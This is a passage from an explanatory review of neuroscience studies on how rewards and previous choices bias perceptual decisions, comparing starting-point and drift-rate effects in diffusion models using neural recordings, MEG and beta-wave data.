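The team also ran a within-block test, which is missing for the vmPFC result. For each neuron, they separated trials by whether the reward had a large or small effect on activity before the motion. If this activity set the starting point, the fitted bias should have been larger on the large-effect trials, but there was no consistent difference in either region.

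LIP may handle the starting point while the frontal eye field handles the drift rate, or the two experiments may have led the monkeys to use different strategies. Rorie and colleagues changed the rewards from trial to trial and showed the dots for a fixed half-second, while Fan and colleagues kept the rewards the same within a block and let the monkeys decide when to answer. Recording from both areas in the same monkeys on the same task would distinguish between these explanations.

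### Activity left over from the last choice

Urai and colleagues had found in behavioural data that the previous choice can bias both the drift rate and the starting point of the next one. In *Persistent activity in human parietal cortex mediates perceptual choice repetition bias*, Urai and Donner (2022) looked for the source of both effects using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head.

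Sixty people saw two patches of moving dots on each trial and judged whether the motion in the second was stronger or weaker than in the first. The task was purely perceptual, with no difference in reward. Among them, 34 tended to repeat their previous answer and 25 tended to alternate.

Two signals persisted from one trial to the next. In people who tended to repeat their answers, fast gamma activity in the parietal cortex remained higher after they had answered "stronger". Slower beta waves over the motor areas still reflected which hand had pressed the key. The team added the trial-by-trial values of both signals to a diffusion model. The parietal signal predicted a drift bias towards repeating the last answer, and the motor signal predicted a starting-point bias towards alternating.

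The parietal result contradicts the simplest version of the prediction. The signal was already present during the first patch, before there was anything to judge, and its level then also predicted the drift bias. A difference in activity before the evidence appears therefore doesn't have to produce a biased starting point. It can persist and influence accumulation throughout, as an offset in an input signal would.

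The evidence that the parietal signal affects drift while the motor signal affects the starting point is modest. Both effects were only just significant (p = 0.043 and 0.045, respectively), and the motor effect disappeared when the team measured the signal later in the trial. The evidence that the parietal signal contributes to choice repetition is stronger, because that signal, unlike the motor signal, statistically accounted for part of the influence of one choice on the next.

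A drift bias might also arise because rewards or past choices change how the brain represents the stimulus. Fan and colleagues think this is likely for rewards. Urai and Donner argue against it for past choices, because the parietal area with the persistent signal did not reflect motion strength. They suggest that the signal joins the sensory evidence on its way to the integrator.

### A starting point that moves

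Even in motor areas, the starting point may change over time. Corbett and colleagues used a perceptual task with unequal rewards and tracked the preparation of each hand by measuring beta waves, which weaken as a movement approaches. In one condition, 0.75 seconds after the cue, preparation for the more valuable response was 33% of the way to the level at which people responded, and preparation for the less valuable one was 14% of the way. But preparation for the less valuable response was rising faster, by 178 percentage points per second against 133. When the dots appeared about a tenth of a second later, the gap had shrunk from 19 points to less than 15, and at those rates it would have closed within another third of a second.

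The size of the head start therefore depended on when the dots appeared. The brief push towards the more valuable answer followed about 0.1 seconds later, which was too late to be a starting point but before the dots could have been evaluated. A standard diffusion model in which value changed only the starting point fitted the behaviour far worse than the team's best model, although both had 14 free parameters. *Mechanisms of Value-Biased Prioritization in Fast Sensorimotor Decision Making* (Afacan-Seref, 2020) likewise concludes that in very fast decisions value strongly affects the drift rate as well as the starting point, and that the drift has to change over time.

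Those people knew in advance which hand would give the more valuable answer. The people choosing between albums did not, because the preferred category appeared on the left in some trials and on the right in others. Someone who preferred rock could favour it before the albums appeared, but she couldn't favour a key until she had seen which side the rock album was on. If her brain accumulates evidence for "left" or "right", her bias can affect the total only after the options are visible. It would still appear as a starting-point bias in a fitted model, as long as she recognised the albums before she began to compare them.
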